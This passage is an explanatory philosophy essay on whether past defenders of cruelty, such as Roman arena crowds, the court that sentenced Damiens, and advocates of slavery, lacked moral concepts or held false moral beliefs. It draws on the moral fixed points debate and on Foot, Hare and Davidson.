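# Did past defenders of cruelty lack moral concepts or hold false moral beliefs?

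## The question and the ideas it rests on

In the first century CE, a Roman could spend the midday interval at the amphitheatre watching men without helmets or shields kill one another. In his *Moral Epistles*, the Stoic philosopher Seneca describes going to one of these shows hoping for light relief and finding "pure murder". The crowd demanded that each killer face a fresh opponent, and it kept the latest winner for another butchering. Seneca also records spectators at the games shouting "Kill him! Lash him! Burn him". Suppose one of these spectators cheered every death and saw nothing wrong with it. Most people now would say he was badly mistaken, but philosophers disagree about what kind of mistake he made.

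According to the incompetence diagnosis, the defender of cruelty lacked the concept of moral wrongness, or grasped it too poorly to see that it covers killing for fun. According to the error diagnosis, he had the concept but held false beliefs. These might have been moral, for instance that a robber's death is no loss, or factual, for instance that the shows kept the city orderly.

The dispute matters more because he was not unusual. Thousands of people around him thought as he did, so accusing him of conceptual incompetence looks like accusing much of his society of it too. Three groups from the past are the hardest cases for that accusation.

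Roman audiences watched gladiators fight for about seven centuries. Archaeology's *The Roman Arena* dates the first recorded gladiatorial combat in Rome to 264 BCE, in the city's cattle market, and the Royal Armouries' *The World of the Gladiators* dates the last match to the mid-fifth century CE. The Romans built the Colosseum between 72 and 80 CE, and towns across the empire had their own amphitheatres.

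Crowds watched public torture in the squares of European cities into the eighteenth century. In March 1757 a Paris court condemned Robert-François Damiens, who had stabbed Louis XV. *The Sentence against Damiens (1757)* contains the court's orders to burn his right hand, pour molten lead and boiling oil on his wounds, and then have four horses pull him apart. According to the clerks' record, in World History Commons' *Decree of the Parlement of Paris against Robert–François Damiens*, this happened at the Place de Grève "in the presence of the people".

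Aristotle argued for slavery in Greece in the fourth century BCE, and educated people in the American South were still publishing arguments for it when the Civil War began in 1861. The philosopher Catherine Wilson explains in *Was it Always True that Slavery was Wrong?* that Aristotle thought slavery natural because he took the universe to be a hierarchy. He was defending an institution in which the law let owners beat slaves, kill them or work them to death.

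### Lacking a concept and holding a false belief

Two examples from arithmetic show how lacking a concept differs from holding a false belief. A child who can count and share out sweets may never have met the idea of a prime number, a whole number above 1 that can be divided exactly only by 1 and itself. Such a child has no view about whether 91 is prime, not even a mistaken one, because she cannot yet understand the question.

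A student who knows the definition of a prime divides 91 by 2, 3 and 5, gets a remainder each time, and concludes that 91 is prime. He is wrong, because 7 times 13 is 91, but he has the concept of a prime and could not make this mistake without it. If someone shows him the multiplication, he will give up his belief because it fails by his own standards. The child would have to learn what a prime is before such a demonstration could mean anything to her.

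Many cases are less clear. Someone might apply the word "prime" to every odd number, including 9 and 15. He may have a muddled grasp of the concept of a prime, or he may have attached the word to the concept of an odd number. Philosophers with rival accounts of what it takes to possess a concept will disagree about which is true, and the man in the amphitheatre could be more like him than like the child or the student.

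A concept, as the term is used here, is a way of thinking of something, such as being prime or being wrong. The same concept can figure in many beliefs, and people who disagree can share it. For example, two people can disagree about whether 91 is prime only if both are thinking about primes. A proposition is what a person believes or denies, such as that 91 is prime, and it is made up of concepts.

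In *The moral fixed points*, the paper at the centre of the debate, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2014) take this view of concepts and trace it from Aristotle to the logician Gottlob Frege. They add that concepts are abstract and do not depend on anyone using them in thought or language. So a whole society could fail to grasp a concept that later people use.

It also follows that concepts are distinct from words. The English word "wrong" might have meant something else, and a Roman speaking Latin never used it. The incompetence diagnosis is correct only if nothing in his speech or thought properly expressed the concept that "wrong" expresses in English. A gap in his vocabulary would be some evidence of that, but it would not be conclusive.

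### Conceptual truth

A conceptual truth is a proposition that is true because of the nature of the concepts in it, so that fully understanding it is enough to see that it is true. Evers and Streumer (2016), in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, use the stock example that unmarried men are bachelors.

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau give a more exact condition. The proposition that x is F is a conceptual truth if it is part of the nature of the concept F that anything falling under x must also fall under F. So "recreational slaughter of a fellow person is wrong" is a conceptual truth if the concept of being wrong, by its nature, applies to every such slaughter, at least in a world sufficiently like ours. If so, a person who thinks otherwise has missed something about wrongness itself.

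They have no general test for conceptual truth, but they list four signs of it:

- The proposition is necessarily true if it is true at all.
- It helps to fix what the subject matter is. Someone who rejects "God is a perfect being" but carries on talking theology may well be using a different concept of God.
- Denying it tends to bewilder people who are competent with the concepts. Their example is the principle that sets with the same members are the same set.
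- A person can know it just by understanding the concepts and how they are related.

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau treat these signs as evidence and accept that a proposition could show all four without being a conceptual truth. The bewilderment sign is hard to apply to the past. A Roman who heard someone deny that killing for fun is wrong might not have been bewildered. His reaction would be evidence that the proposition is not a conceptual truth only if he was competent with the concept, and whether he was is the point in dispute.

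Conceptual truths need not be obvious, either. Many philosophers once took knowledge to be justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples, and the claim that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge is now a good candidate for a conceptual truth. The philosophers who had missed this still had the concept of knowledge. Similarly, the student who thinks 91 is prime understands what a prime is. Thought alone can settle whether 91 is prime, so "91 is not prime" is arguably a conceptual truth too.

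How evident a conceptual truth is therefore affects what we can conclude when someone misses it. If the truth is hard to see, the person may only have thought too little or made a mistake in reasoning. Those explanations are less plausible if it is obvious. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau consider the moral propositions they discuss highly evident, though not maximally so, and they accept that someone can deny a conceptual truth without being incoherent.

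### Pro tanto wrongness and the moral fixed points

An act is pro tanto wrong if something counts morally against it, even if other considerations outweigh that. For example, breaking a promise to meet a friend for lunch is pro tanto wrong, but it is the right thing to do if keeping the promise would mean driving past a road accident without stopping to help.

A Roman who thought that killing a robber was justified on balance, because it frightened other robbers, has not denied that the killing was pro tanto wrong. He denies that only if he thinks nothing at all counted against it.

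A moral fixed point is a basic moral proposition that Cuneo and Shafer-Landau hold to be a conceptual truth. They think that any reasonably comprehensive and consistent moral system for creatures like us must include a range of these propositions, and that a code without them would be another kind of code, as rules of prudence or taste are. Their examples include that it is pro tanto wrong "to engage in the recreational slaughter of a fellow person", "to humiliate others simply for pleasure" and "to impose severe burdens on others simply because of their physical appearance". The published list has ten entries, some of them gentler, such as that there is some moral reason to help people in distress when helping is very easy and takes very little sacrifice. They call the list incomplete and allow that it may include something that does not belong.

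The qualifiers limit what the fixed points cover. "Recreational" restricts the first example to killing for sport, so it does not cover killing as punishment or in war. "Fellow person" leaves room for dispute about who counts as a person. "Simply for pleasure" excludes humiliating a victim for some further purpose, however bad. A person can therefore support a great deal of cruelty without rejecting any fixed point as written. Anyone who brings the incompetence charge against a historical group has to show that its members denied the proposition with its qualifiers included.

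Strictly, each fixed point on the list holds for beings like us in worlds like ours. Such beings are mortal and embodied, feel pain and can make friends, and such worlds have roughly our laws of nature. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau add this qualification to guard against strange possibilities, such as a world in which people who are killed spontaneously regenerate soon afterwards. The fixed points still apply to the man in the amphitheatre, because Rome was a world like ours.

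Evers and Streumer dispute that the fixed points are conceptual truths. They point out that the concept of wrongness does not guarantee that anything is in fact wrong, just as the concept of God does not guarantee that God exists. At most, they argue, it is a conceptual truth that if anything is wrong, recreational slaughter of a fellow person is. They are defending moral error theorists, philosophers who think that nothing at all is wrong. (Error theory is a claim about morality as a whole and is unrelated to the error diagnosis of past cruelty.) Under their amendment, an error theorist can deny that such slaughter is wrong without denying a conceptual truth. The historical question remains, though, because a Roman who thought that theft or cowardice was wrong accepted that something is wrong, and the amended proposition then commits him to the original one.

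In *The Moral Universe* (2024), written with John Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau still argue that a range of substantive moral truths are conceptual truths. In their 2014 paper, they say that someone who denies all the fixed points has a "conceptual deficiency". The term covers lacking a concept, grasping it poorly or confusedly, and failing to acknowledge what it plainly implies.

### What a spectator's behaviour reveals

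To say that a spectator denied a moral proposition, we need some evidence that he had a view about it. He may attend a killing, enjoy it, approve of it, or assert that it is right. People can do some of these without the others, and only the last two clearly express a moral judgement.

People attended the Roman games for many reasons. The classicist Kathleen Coleman, in *Paradoxes of the Roman Arena*, observes that the whole community, including the upper classes, was evidently supposed to be represented at the shows. Local councillors had reserved seats with armrests, and the Colosseum had places inscribed for envoys from as far away as Cadiz. A councillor may have gone simply because other councillors did. Seneca also attended, although he hated what he saw.

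We can learn more about a person from what he enjoys, but he can enjoy something against his own judgement. In the *Confessions*, Augustine writes that his friend Alypius, who went to Rome in the late fourth century to study law, detested the gladiatorial shows. Fellow students dragged him into the amphitheatre, where he kept his eyes shut until a roar from the crowd made him look. Then he could not turn away. He shouted with the rest, and afterwards he wanted to come back and bring others with him.

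Augustine wrote this as a bishop, to draw a lesson about pride and grace, and phrases such as "guilty contest" are his own, so the story is weak evidence of what Alypius was thinking. But nothing in it suggests that Alypius was given a reason to think the shows acceptable, or that he came to think so. Pleasure overcame him. To other spectators, he would have looked no different from a man who had never seen anything wrong with the killing.

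To approve of a practice morally is to judge it right or at least permissible. A person can do this silently, so historians usually have to infer it. Shouts are poor evidence of approval. "Kill him!", for example, is a command, which shows what the shouter wants at that moment and cannot be true or false.

Assertions are easier to work with, because one can ask which concepts a speaker would need in order to make them. Seneca imagines someone answering his complaint about the midday killings with "But he was a highway robber; he killed a man!" This claim is meant to justify the killing, but Seneca wrote the line himself, for an opponent he is about to rebuke. Coleman notes that no account of a day at the games survives, that no gladiator left reminiscences, and that serious Roman literature gives the arena only cursory remarks. The record therefore contains many signs that arena audiences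 attended and enjoyed the games, but very few of their assertions. The defenders of slavery, by contrast, said at length what they thought was right and why, although many of them had money at stake and may not have believed all of it.

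## The argument from denial to conceptual incompetence

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau introduced the moral fixed points to defend moral nonnaturalism, not to judge Romans or slaveholders. Nonnaturalism is the view that there are moral truths and that the facts scientists study do not by themselves make those truths true. Critics find such truths mysterious and doubt that anyone could know them. If some of them are conceptual truths, nonnaturalists can reply that people know them by understanding the concepts involved, much as they know that whatever is actual is possible. This reply leads to the charge of incompetence, because if understanding a proposition is enough to see that it is true, someone who considers it and denies it has probably not fully understood it.

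### From conceptual truth to deficiency

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau first argue that the fixed points show all four signs of conceptual truth. One sign is that denying such a truth should cause bewilderment. Their best evidence for this comes from Sharon Street, a philosopher who rejects the moral realism they defend. She writes that it seems "almost crazy" to deny that slaughtering a baby in front of its captive mother is wrong.

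The theory behind these signs is that a fixed point is true because of the nature, or essence, of its concepts. One might object that the concept of being wrong is too thin to contain anything about pain, death or human bodies. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau answer with the philosopher Kit Fine's distinction between immediate and mediate essence. The set whose only member is Socrates has Socrates as a member by its immediate essence. Socrates is essentially human, so the set has a human member by its mediate essence, although its definition does not mention humanity.

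Cuneo and Shafer-Landau sketch a similar chain for wrongness. Only the conduct of rational agents can be wrong. Rational agents can form and carry out intentions. Ordinary human beings are rational agents, and they are mortal, have bodies and can suffer. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau accept that this does not prove that the wrongness of recreational slaughter is a conceptual truth, though it illustrates how facts about creatures like us could enter into such a truth. They grant that people may find it hard to see a truth at the end of a long chain, but think the fixed points take little reflection to see.

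To show what follows for someone who denies them, they imagine a nihilist. He has ordinary factual beliefs (he knows, for instance, that people do not enjoy pain) but sincerely denies every fixed point. He need not be a monster, and the killing of a child may horrify him. Even so, they say, he has a conceptual deficiency, which could take any of four forms:

- He lacks a relevant concept, such as the concept of being wrong.
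- He has an inadequate grasp of it, and does not see that it applies to some paradigm cases.
- He has a confused grasp of it. He may think, for example, that wrongness does not apply to what people do to an out-group, "such as those conquered in battle".
- He fails to appreciate or acknowledge what the concept plainly implies, because something in his psychology or situation prevents it.

The man who exempts the conquered may think it monstrous to murder a neighbour. He sounds less like a philosophical nihilist than like many people in the historical record. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau illustrate a failure to acknowledge plain implications with a philosopher whom sceptical arguments have persuaded that there are no moral truths. They also discuss the Nazi leader Hermann Göring, who justified the slaughter he ordered by his love of his people, and agree that someone like him need not be confused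 about moral concepts at all. They allow that a denier may have a serious moral deficiency as well as a conceptual one, and that the conceptual deficiency may not be the more fundamental of the two.

### Denying one fixed point and denying many

Most real people who deny a fixed point accept most of the others. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau say in a footnote that someone who rejects only some of the fixed points is "to that extent an incompetent moral thinker", and that someone who rejects a large number is "not really thinking about morality at all". They do not say how many a person must reject to fall into the second group.

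A soldier might see nothing wrong with killing captives for sport, yet keep his promises, be grateful to people who make sacrifices for him, and never humiliate a comrade for fun. According to the footnote, he is thinking about morality but is incompetent on one point. If everyone around him agreed, the same verdict would apply to them all, but it would still be much weaker than the claim that their society had no moral concepts. Swinburne (2024) similarly allows exceptions in *How to Define ‘Moral Realism’*, where he defines a moral system as one that includes "almost all" of certain fixed points.

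Cuneo and Shafer-Landau also consider the immoralist, who sincerely calls recreational slaughter good or admirable. They think he may be using these words in a nonmoral sense, perhaps to mean that the slaughter serves his own ends or his group's. In that case he and his critics are using the same words for different concepts, so they have no moral disagreement, though they may still disagree about what there is most reason to do. If he means the words morally, then in their view he has made a conceptual error. They stress that he could still be highly intelligent and well informed about nonmoral facts.

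A Roman who called the games a fine thing may not have fully grasped the concept of wrongness. Or he might have meant that they were splendid, or good for the city, in which case he did not deny any fixed point. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau think no one could fully grasp the concept and simply be mistaken about slaughter, because full competence includes being disposed to affirm the fixed points when one thinks about them.

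Cuneo and Shafer-Landau also claim that the fixed points have gained "near-universal endorsement across times and cultures", but they cite no historians or anthropologists in support. If a historian found a society that denied one of the fixed points, that would count against this claim, but not against their claim that all fully competent people accept the fixed points, because they would class the society's members as less than fully competent. They give the same reply to sceptics who argue from moral disagreement, though they admit that it protects only the fixed points and not other moral beliefs. Historical evidence can count against their theory only if we can establish that people were competent without first asking whether they accepted the fixed points.

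### The objection from history

A critic who thinks we can establish this may run the argument backwards:

1. If the fixed points are conceptual truths, anyone who denies one of them is conceptually deficient.
2. Whole societies in the past denied at least one of them.
3. The people in those societies were not conceptually deficient.
4. So the fixed points that they denied are not conceptual truths.

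The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of the fixed points has to reject at least one of them.

People who deny a conceptual truth are not always deficient, as the philosophers before Gettier show. Kyriacou's *From Moral Fixed Points to Epistemic Fixed Points* even lists Gettier's conclusion among the fixed points about knowledge and rationality. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau similarly allow that all the moral fixed points might follow from one supreme moral principle, and that competent people might reject this principle without showing any sign of deficiency.

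Because Cuneo and Shafer-Landau hold that the fixed points are highly evident, they cannot say that past societies merely overlooked something difficult. Another philosopher could hold that the wrongness of killing captives for sport is a conceptual truth that many people were slow to notice, as philosophers were slow to notice the gap between justified true belief and knowledge. But she could no longer dismiss people who deny the fixed points as conceptually incompetent, and being able to do so is much of what made the theory attractive to nonnaturalists.

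The claim that whole societies denied a fixed point is also open to doubt. People can attend a killing and enjoy it without denying that it is wrong. They can also accept a rule but exclude some people from the group it protects, which is a scope restriction. Someone who agrees that it is wrong to slaughter a fellow person for fun, but thinks a captive is not a fellow person, has not denied any fixed point.

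The remaining claim is that these people were not deficient. Aristotle wrote one of the most influential books on ethics, so it is hard to believe that he lacked moral concepts. But his competence on other subjects does not settle whether he fully grasped what wrongness applies to, and under the footnote on partial rejection, he would count as deficient only to the extent of his denial.

Some of the objection's force also comes from an ambiguity in "deficient". If a deficient person is someone who lacks the concept of wrongness or is muddled about it, then Aristotle plausibly was not deficient, but it is much less plausible that everyone who denies a fixed point is. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau can make that general claim because they also count as deficient people who fail to acknowledge a plain implication. In this broader sense, Aristotle may well have been deficient. So whichever sense a critic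 uses throughout, one of the objection's premises is doubtful.

### Narrow and broad readings of the fixed points

The number of people the charge applies to depends on how strictly one reads the fixed points. If every qualifier counts, they are very easy to accept. One fixed point is that killing many innocent people to satisfy a mild desire is pro tanto wrong. A man can agree and still go to the amphitheatre for an afternoon's entertainment, because he thinks the men who die there are criminals. A judge who orders the torture of an assassin can agree that it is wrong to torture people just because they have inconvenienced you. A slaveholder can agree that no one should bear severe burdens simply because of physical appearance, and claim that he holds slaves because they are naturally inferior.

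On this reading, the claim of near-universal endorsement is believable. But if all these men could accept the fixed points without changing how they acted, the fixed points do not by themselves condemn what they did.

A broad reading drops the qualifiers, so that killing people as a show is wrong whatever they have done, and owning them is wrong whatever they are like. The practices were wrong by these principles, but a great many people rejected the principles. It is then no longer true that almost everyone has endorsed the fixed points, and Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's footnote would make whole populations incompetent to that extent. The principles also look less like conceptual truths, because few people at the midday killings would have been bewildered to hear someone call a murderer's death a fair spectacle.

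The narrow reading rules out more than it seems to, though. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau expect a moral system to yield verdicts on particular cases partly by drawing on factual claims, and they think people can infer further moral knowledge from the fixed points. Suppose the midday killings really were recreation and the talk of punishment was an excuse. Then they were recreational slaughter, and wrong by the fixed point, whatever the spectators told themselves. Or suppose the people a slaveholder owned were not naturally inferior, and he really went only by their colour. Then he was imposing severe burdens on them because of their appearance.

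But a spectator or slaveholder who erred in this way was mistaken about the facts or deceived himself about his motives. He may have fully understood what it means for something to be wrong. This is the error diagnosis. A philosopher who reads the fixed points narrowly can accept it for most of the past and still hold that those points are conceptual truths.

### Does "deficiency" just mean false belief?

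Some people probably did deny a fixed point as written. Suppose the soldier who kills captives for sport has no doubt that they are people, has no further purpose in killing them, and thinks nothing counts against it. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could say that he has a confused grasp of wrongness. One could equally say that he understands wrongness but falsely believes that captives have no claim to their lives.

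One of these descriptions can be true without the other. If the soldier thinks it wrong to break a truce with the same enemies, he applies the concept of wrongness to what people do to them, and his mistake is about killing. If he cannot make sense of the idea of wronging an enemy at all, it is more plausible that his concept of wrongness is confused, or that he is using some other concept.

The two diagnoses are harder to separate when the supposed deficiency is a failure to acknowledge what a concept plainly implies. A person with this deficiency has the concept and need not be confused about it. He has failed to draw a conclusion from it, and so he holds a false moral belief, just as he does on the error diagnosis. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau also trace many deficiencies to bias, prejudice, irrationality, factual ignorance or limited imagination, and anyone who thought that past defenders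 of cruelty were merely mistaken would probably explain their mistakes in a similar way.

Calling this person's error "conceptual" does add something even here. If Cuneo and Shafer-Landau are right, he needs no new information and could find his mistake by thinking harder about a concept he already has. That would be false of a slaveholder whose error was about the abilities of the people he owned. But this kind of error hardly amounts to incompetence, and the student who thinks that 91 is prime arguably makes it too. Anyone who calls a past society conceptually incompetent, in a sense that the error diagnosis does not already cover, has to claim that its members lacked moral concepts or had a poor or confused grasp of them. These charges are stronger and need evidence beyond the denial itself.

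### Evidence for a charge of deficiency

Ingram (2015), in *The Moral Fixed Points: Reply to Cuneo and Shafer-Landau*, demands such evidence on behalf of moral error theorists, who think that nothing is morally wrong. Ingram, who is sympathetic to nonnaturalism, accepts that one can call error theorists deficient and still take their arguments seriously, but he asks whether they really are deficient. He argues that they cannot lack or misunderstand moral concepts, because they agree with nonnaturalists about what moral claims mean and dispute only whether anything in the world makes those claims true. The accusation must then be that they fail to appreciate what their concepts imply, which Ingram considers ad hoc unless someone supports it independently.

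Cuneo and Shafer-Landau gave some support for the charge that error theorists are conceptually deficient. They said that error theorists use a bad method, because they give up highly evident moral claims on the basis of controversial philosophical ones. Ingram replies that philosophers often do this, for instance when they deny that time is real or that people have free will. He describes a respectable route to error theory, in which a philosopher puts her moral intuitions in order, looks for a theory that vindicates them, revises the theory when it fails, and accepts that the intuitions were mistaken only when no revision works. If error theorists reason this way, their method is not evidence of deficiency, and Ingram concludes that we may deny that the fixed points are conceptual truths.

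Ingram's demand applies just as well to past societies, but his defence of error theorists does not, because a man shouting in the amphitheatre had not tried to vindicate his moral intuitions and reluctantly given up. Evers and Streumer argue that the fixed points may be conceptual truths only on the condition that something is wrong, but this does not help the man either, since he presumably thought that some things were wrong. There is also plenty of independent evidence that people in the past were prejudiced, ignorant of relevant facts and attached to institutions they profited from. But these facts would explain a false belief as well as they would explain conceptual incompetence.

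Kyriacou (2017), in *Moral Fixed Points and Conceptual Deficiency*, tries to supply the missing support. He observes that Ingram and his opponents agree that if there are moral fixed points, error theorists are conceptually deficient. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau affirm the fixed points and infer the deficiency, whereas Ingram denies the deficiency and infers that there are no fixed points. Kyriacou objects that Ingram has not otherwise explained why the fixed points show the four signs of conceptual truth. He then suggests that someone who does not see that torturing children for fun is wrong may be callous, sadistic, egocentric or cold-hearted, and that such vices may keep her from seeing what the concept of wrongness covers. As evidence he cites work on psychopaths, who according to some psychologists and philosophers may process words such as "rape" and "kill" as if they were neutral, like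 "table" and "tree".

He does not think error theorists are like this. They find the fixed points as intuitive as anyone else does, but a philosophical theory leads them to resist what they intuitively grasp. He calls them only "meta-conceptually" deficient.

Callousness is a doubtful explanation of what a whole population believed, though it is natural to suspect it in people who enjoyed watching others die. One problem is that we would need evidence of callousness apart from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. If the only reason to call Roman spectators callous is that they approved of the games, their callousness cannot independently support the claim that they misunderstood wrongness. Historians have little except the record of the practice and what people wrote about it, whereas psychologists can examine a psychopath's responses across many situations.

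General callousness also fits the pattern poorly. A callous person should be cold towards most people, but a man might be tender with his children and loyal to his friends and feel nothing for a captive. A belief that captives do not matter, or deserve what they get, explains this selectiveness better. It could also explain the coldness, since people tend not to pity those whose suffering they think deserved. And a callous person may know that what he is doing is wrong and not care.

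Kyriacou notes that his account could do without the language of vice. A defender of the fixed points could then appeal to upbringing, which a whole population is more likely to share than vice. Children who grew up with the games might never have learned to see killing a convict for entertainment as needing justification. But a society can also teach its children false beliefs, so one would still have to find out which had happened.

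Kyriacou's treatment of error theorists may be more useful for understanding past defenders of cruelty than his remarks about vice. An educated slaveholder could have felt that it was wrong to sell a child away from its mother, and then explained the feeling away with a theory of natural hierarchy. He would have grasped the moral point and resisted it for theoretical reasons, as Kyriacou says error theorists do. He would therefore have been competent with the concept of wrongness but held a false theory.

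### The later debate

Ingram's reply to Kyriacou, *Are Moral Error Theorists Intellectually Vicious?* (2018), argues that we are very unlikely to find the evidence needed to charge error theorists with vice, and that the fixed points view "remains in serious trouble". Kyriacou defended the view again in *Moral Fixed Points, Error Theory and Intellectual Vice* (2023). Both papers concern the few philosophers who reject morality as a whole, whereas most people who watched and defended cruelty in the past accepted morality and made exceptions to it.

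In *The Moral Universe*, Bengson and colleagues keep the central claim that the fixed points are conceptual truths. They distinguish two types of conceptual deficiency, instead of the four forms listed in the 2014 paper, and follow their diagnosis of the nihilist with "a plea for humility". They acknowledge that many people have ignored or repudiated the moral order, but only those who repudiated it have denied a fixed point. The programme for Harvard University's two-day workshop on the book, *Exploring The Moral Universe* (2025), lists eight talks, including Sarah McGrath's on how we know the fixed points, but none has a title about past societies.

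The book's examples bring the theory closer to history. One fixed point in its introduction, that parents must protect their children from lethal danger, has none of the narrow qualifiers in the 2014 list. Some Greek and Roman parents left unwanted newborns outdoors, where they died unless a stranger picked them up. A father who did this might have denied that he had a duty to protect his children, or he might have accepted the duty but thought that a baby he had not yet taken into the family was not one of his children.

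## Tests for whether someone has a moral concept

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a concept, and the answer determines what would count as independent evidence that a past defender of cruelty had or lacked a moral one. Philippa Foot looked at the reasons a person gives for his judgement, and R. M. Hare at how the judgement guides his conduct. Donald Davidson looked at how far the person's other beliefs agree with ours, and Tyler Burge at the community whose words he uses.

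An invented Roman, Marcus, makes the differences easier to see. He calls it unjust (*iniustum*) when a magistrate takes a bribe or a neighbour moves a boundary stone to steal land. He feels guilty about once cheating his brother out of part of an inheritance, and he blames friends who break their word. At the midday show he watches a condemned robber die. He thinks nothing at all counts against the killing, so he does not even regard it as bad but necessary. If he also accepts that the robber is a fellow person and that the show is recreation, he denies a moral fixed point as written.

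### Foot on the content of moral views

In the 1950s many English-speaking philosophers thought that a moral judgement expresses an attitude or issues a prescription, and that each person decides for himself which facts support it. Foot (1958) replied in *Moral Arguments* with the example of the word "rude". Calling behaviour rude expresses disapproval, but the word applies only to behaviour that causes offence by showing a lack of respect. Someone might call a man rude for walking slowly up to a front door, yet not believe that this offends anybody. Foot argues that this speaker is only using the word, not expressing a strange opinion about what is rude. Similarly, a person who says he is sitting on a pile of hay, and cites as evidence its four wooden legs and hard back, does not believe, even mistakenly, that he is sitting on hay.

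Someone may refuse to discuss etiquette at all, but once they accept the question whether something is rude, they cannot choose for themselves what counts as evidence. Foot thinks moral words work similarly, and that the conditions for using them concern harm, benefit and importance. She does not know what it could mean to call something a duty without trying to show why it matters.

Foot's main argument is that the rival view counts too many principles as moral. If a certain attitude were enough, people who insisted that nobody may "look at hedgehogs in the light of the moon" could have a basic moral principle, even if they admitted that the rule was completely pointless. She developed the argument a year later in "Moral Beliefs". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) describes her example of a man who thinks he has a duty to clasp his hands three times in an hour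 and praises others for doing it. Unless he can connect the clasping with some human good or harm, we have no reason to regard this as a moral view rather than a kind of game.

Foot counts some views that most people find repellent as moral views. Nietzsche wrote that he wanted to increase suffering, and she still considers him a moralist because he defended this by appealing to strength and individuality. She would not if he had argued that suffering puts lines on people's faces. She also accepts that philosophers may draw the boundary of morality in a way that excludes a real moral system, and that they should then correct it. Her standard is looser than Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's, because it allows that a person can reject one of their fixed points and still have a moral view about it, provided he gives the right sort of reason.

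By this standard Marcus clearly has moral concepts. If someone asks him what is unjust about moving a boundary stone, he can answer that the neighbour loses his crop. His view of the robber is also a moral view if he thinks that the man deserved to die or that the show frightens other robbers.

But Marcus might say only that the robber's pain does not count. Foot discusses a man who thinks torture is permissible and counts nothing as harm except harm to himself. She compares him to someone who tells a meeting that a policy is "best" and later says he meant best for himself, and she concludes that he has put himself outside moral discussion. Marcus has not gone that far, since he cares about harm to many other people, but he still has to explain why the robber is different. If he had no explanation and could not see why anyone would want one, Foot could reasonably deny that his opinion about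 the robber was a moral opinion. But to show that he had no moral concepts, we would have to find that he never connected injustice with anything that matters to anyone.

### Hare on the role of moral judgements

Foot criticised Hare, among others. Hare held that to judge an act wrong is to prescribe that nobody, oneself included, do acts of that kind. The judgement must be universal, so a person who makes it must judge every relevantly similar case the same way, whoever is involved. It must also guide action, so anyone who sincerely makes it will try to live by it. Hare put no further limit on what people can morally approve or condemn.

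Hare's best-known argument comes from *The Language of Morals* (1952). A missionary lands on an island of cannibals with a grammar book that gives their word for "good". He applies the word to people who are meek and gentle, while the cannibals apply it to people who are bold and burly and collect more scalps than average. Hare thinks the cannibals would understand the missionary, because both sides use the word to commend people, and that they would really disagree with him about whom to admire. But if the meaning of "good" lay in the qualities that people use it for, the word would mean different things to the missionary and the cannibals, and they wouldn't be disagreeing.

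In *Return to Moral Twin Earth*, Merli (2002) sets out the general form of this argument. People can really disagree only if they mean the same thing by their words. Groups with very different standards for calling something good can really disagree, so those standards cannot be the main part of what "good" means. This conclusion appeals to anyone who studies the past, because it lets a historian credit people with moral views without finding those views at all reasonable.

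The missionary's case does not refute Foot, though. Boldness and success in war bring a community obvious benefits, so she could agree that the cannibals are making evaluations and that the missionary disagrees with them. The case shows that people with very different standards can share an evaluative word, but not that their standards could be anything at all. A pointless rule about hedgehogs is still a problem for Hare. Merli thinks Hare was partly right, but says that trying to identify moral claims by their form alone led him to "some implausible views".

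The demand for universality is hard to meet. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare asks people to imagine themselves in the victim's place and see whether they still accept their principle. A Nazi who thinks that all Jews should die has to accept that he should die too if he turns out to be Jewish. Hare expects most people to give up the principle at this point, but he admits that a fanatic might not, and that logic alone could not defeat him.

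Marcus's remorse about his brother is good evidence that he has moral concepts in Hare's sense, since he condemns in himself what he condemns in others. Whether his approval of the robber's execution is a moral judgement depends on what he would say if he were the condemned man. If he would accept that he too could rightly die for a crowd's entertainment, he has a consistent moral principle, however horrible. He might reply that no citizen should die like this. Hare could allow that as a principle only if it applied to the citizens of any city, and Marcus would then have to accept the same treatment when he was the foreigner. If he would protest in his own case but could not name a relevant difference, his approval of the robber's execution is not a moral judgement by Hare's standard.

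Hare could conclude that Marcus had no moral concepts at all only if he found that calling things unjust had no effect on what Marcus did, demanded of others or regretted.

### Davidson and Cooper on shared belief

Davidson started from the position of an interpreter, who has to work out what a speaker means and what he believes at the same time. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) gives an example involving ketches and yawls, two-masted sailing boats that differ in where the smaller mast stands. A ketch sails past, and your companion says "Look at that handsome yawl". He may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl. But if his eyes are good and he has a clear view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" differently from you and has made no mistake about the boat. The choice between the error diagnosis and the incompetence diagnosis is much like this one.

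One remark is not enough to show whether someone has a moral concept. Davidson's principle of charity tells the interpreter to choose meanings that make most of the speaker's beliefs true, as far as the interpreter can judge. He thought that a belief is about a particular thing only because of its place among many other beliefs. In *Thought and Talk* (1975), he asks whether the ancients who supposedly thought the earth was flat were thinking about the earth at all, if they did not believe that it was one of several large, cool bodies circling a hot star. If an interpreter attributes too many false beliefs about the earth to someone, she loses her reason for saying that those beliefs are about the earth.

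David Cooper's 1978 paper *Moral Relativism* used this idea against moral relativism. Relativists often rely on the possibility of societies with moralities radically different from ours. Cooper argued that we can identify another society's beliefs as moral beliefs only if they agree with ours to a very large extent. If a people's supposed morality had almost nothing in common with ours, we would have no good reason to translate any of their words as "right" or "wrong", so the relativist could not cite them as people with a different morality.

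If Cooper is right, no historian could discover a society that had moral concepts but was wrong about nearly all moral questions, though a society could still be badly wrong about some. It is unclear how much agreement is necessary and what the agreement has to be about. Two societies might agree that harm needs justifying and that promises bind, but disagree about many particular acts. Davidson also accepted that some mistakes are easy to explain, and that an interpreter may understand a person better by attributing such a mistake to him than by interpreting him as right.

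An interpreter who translates Marcus's *iniustum* as "unjust" will agree with most of what he says about bribes, land, inheritances and promises, but will have to attribute one serious mistake to him, about the robber. If she instead translates it as "unjust to a free citizen with no criminal conviction", he makes no mistake, just as your companion makes none about the boat if "yawl" is his word for a ketch. If charity only meant making as many of his statements true as possible, the second translation would be more charitable.

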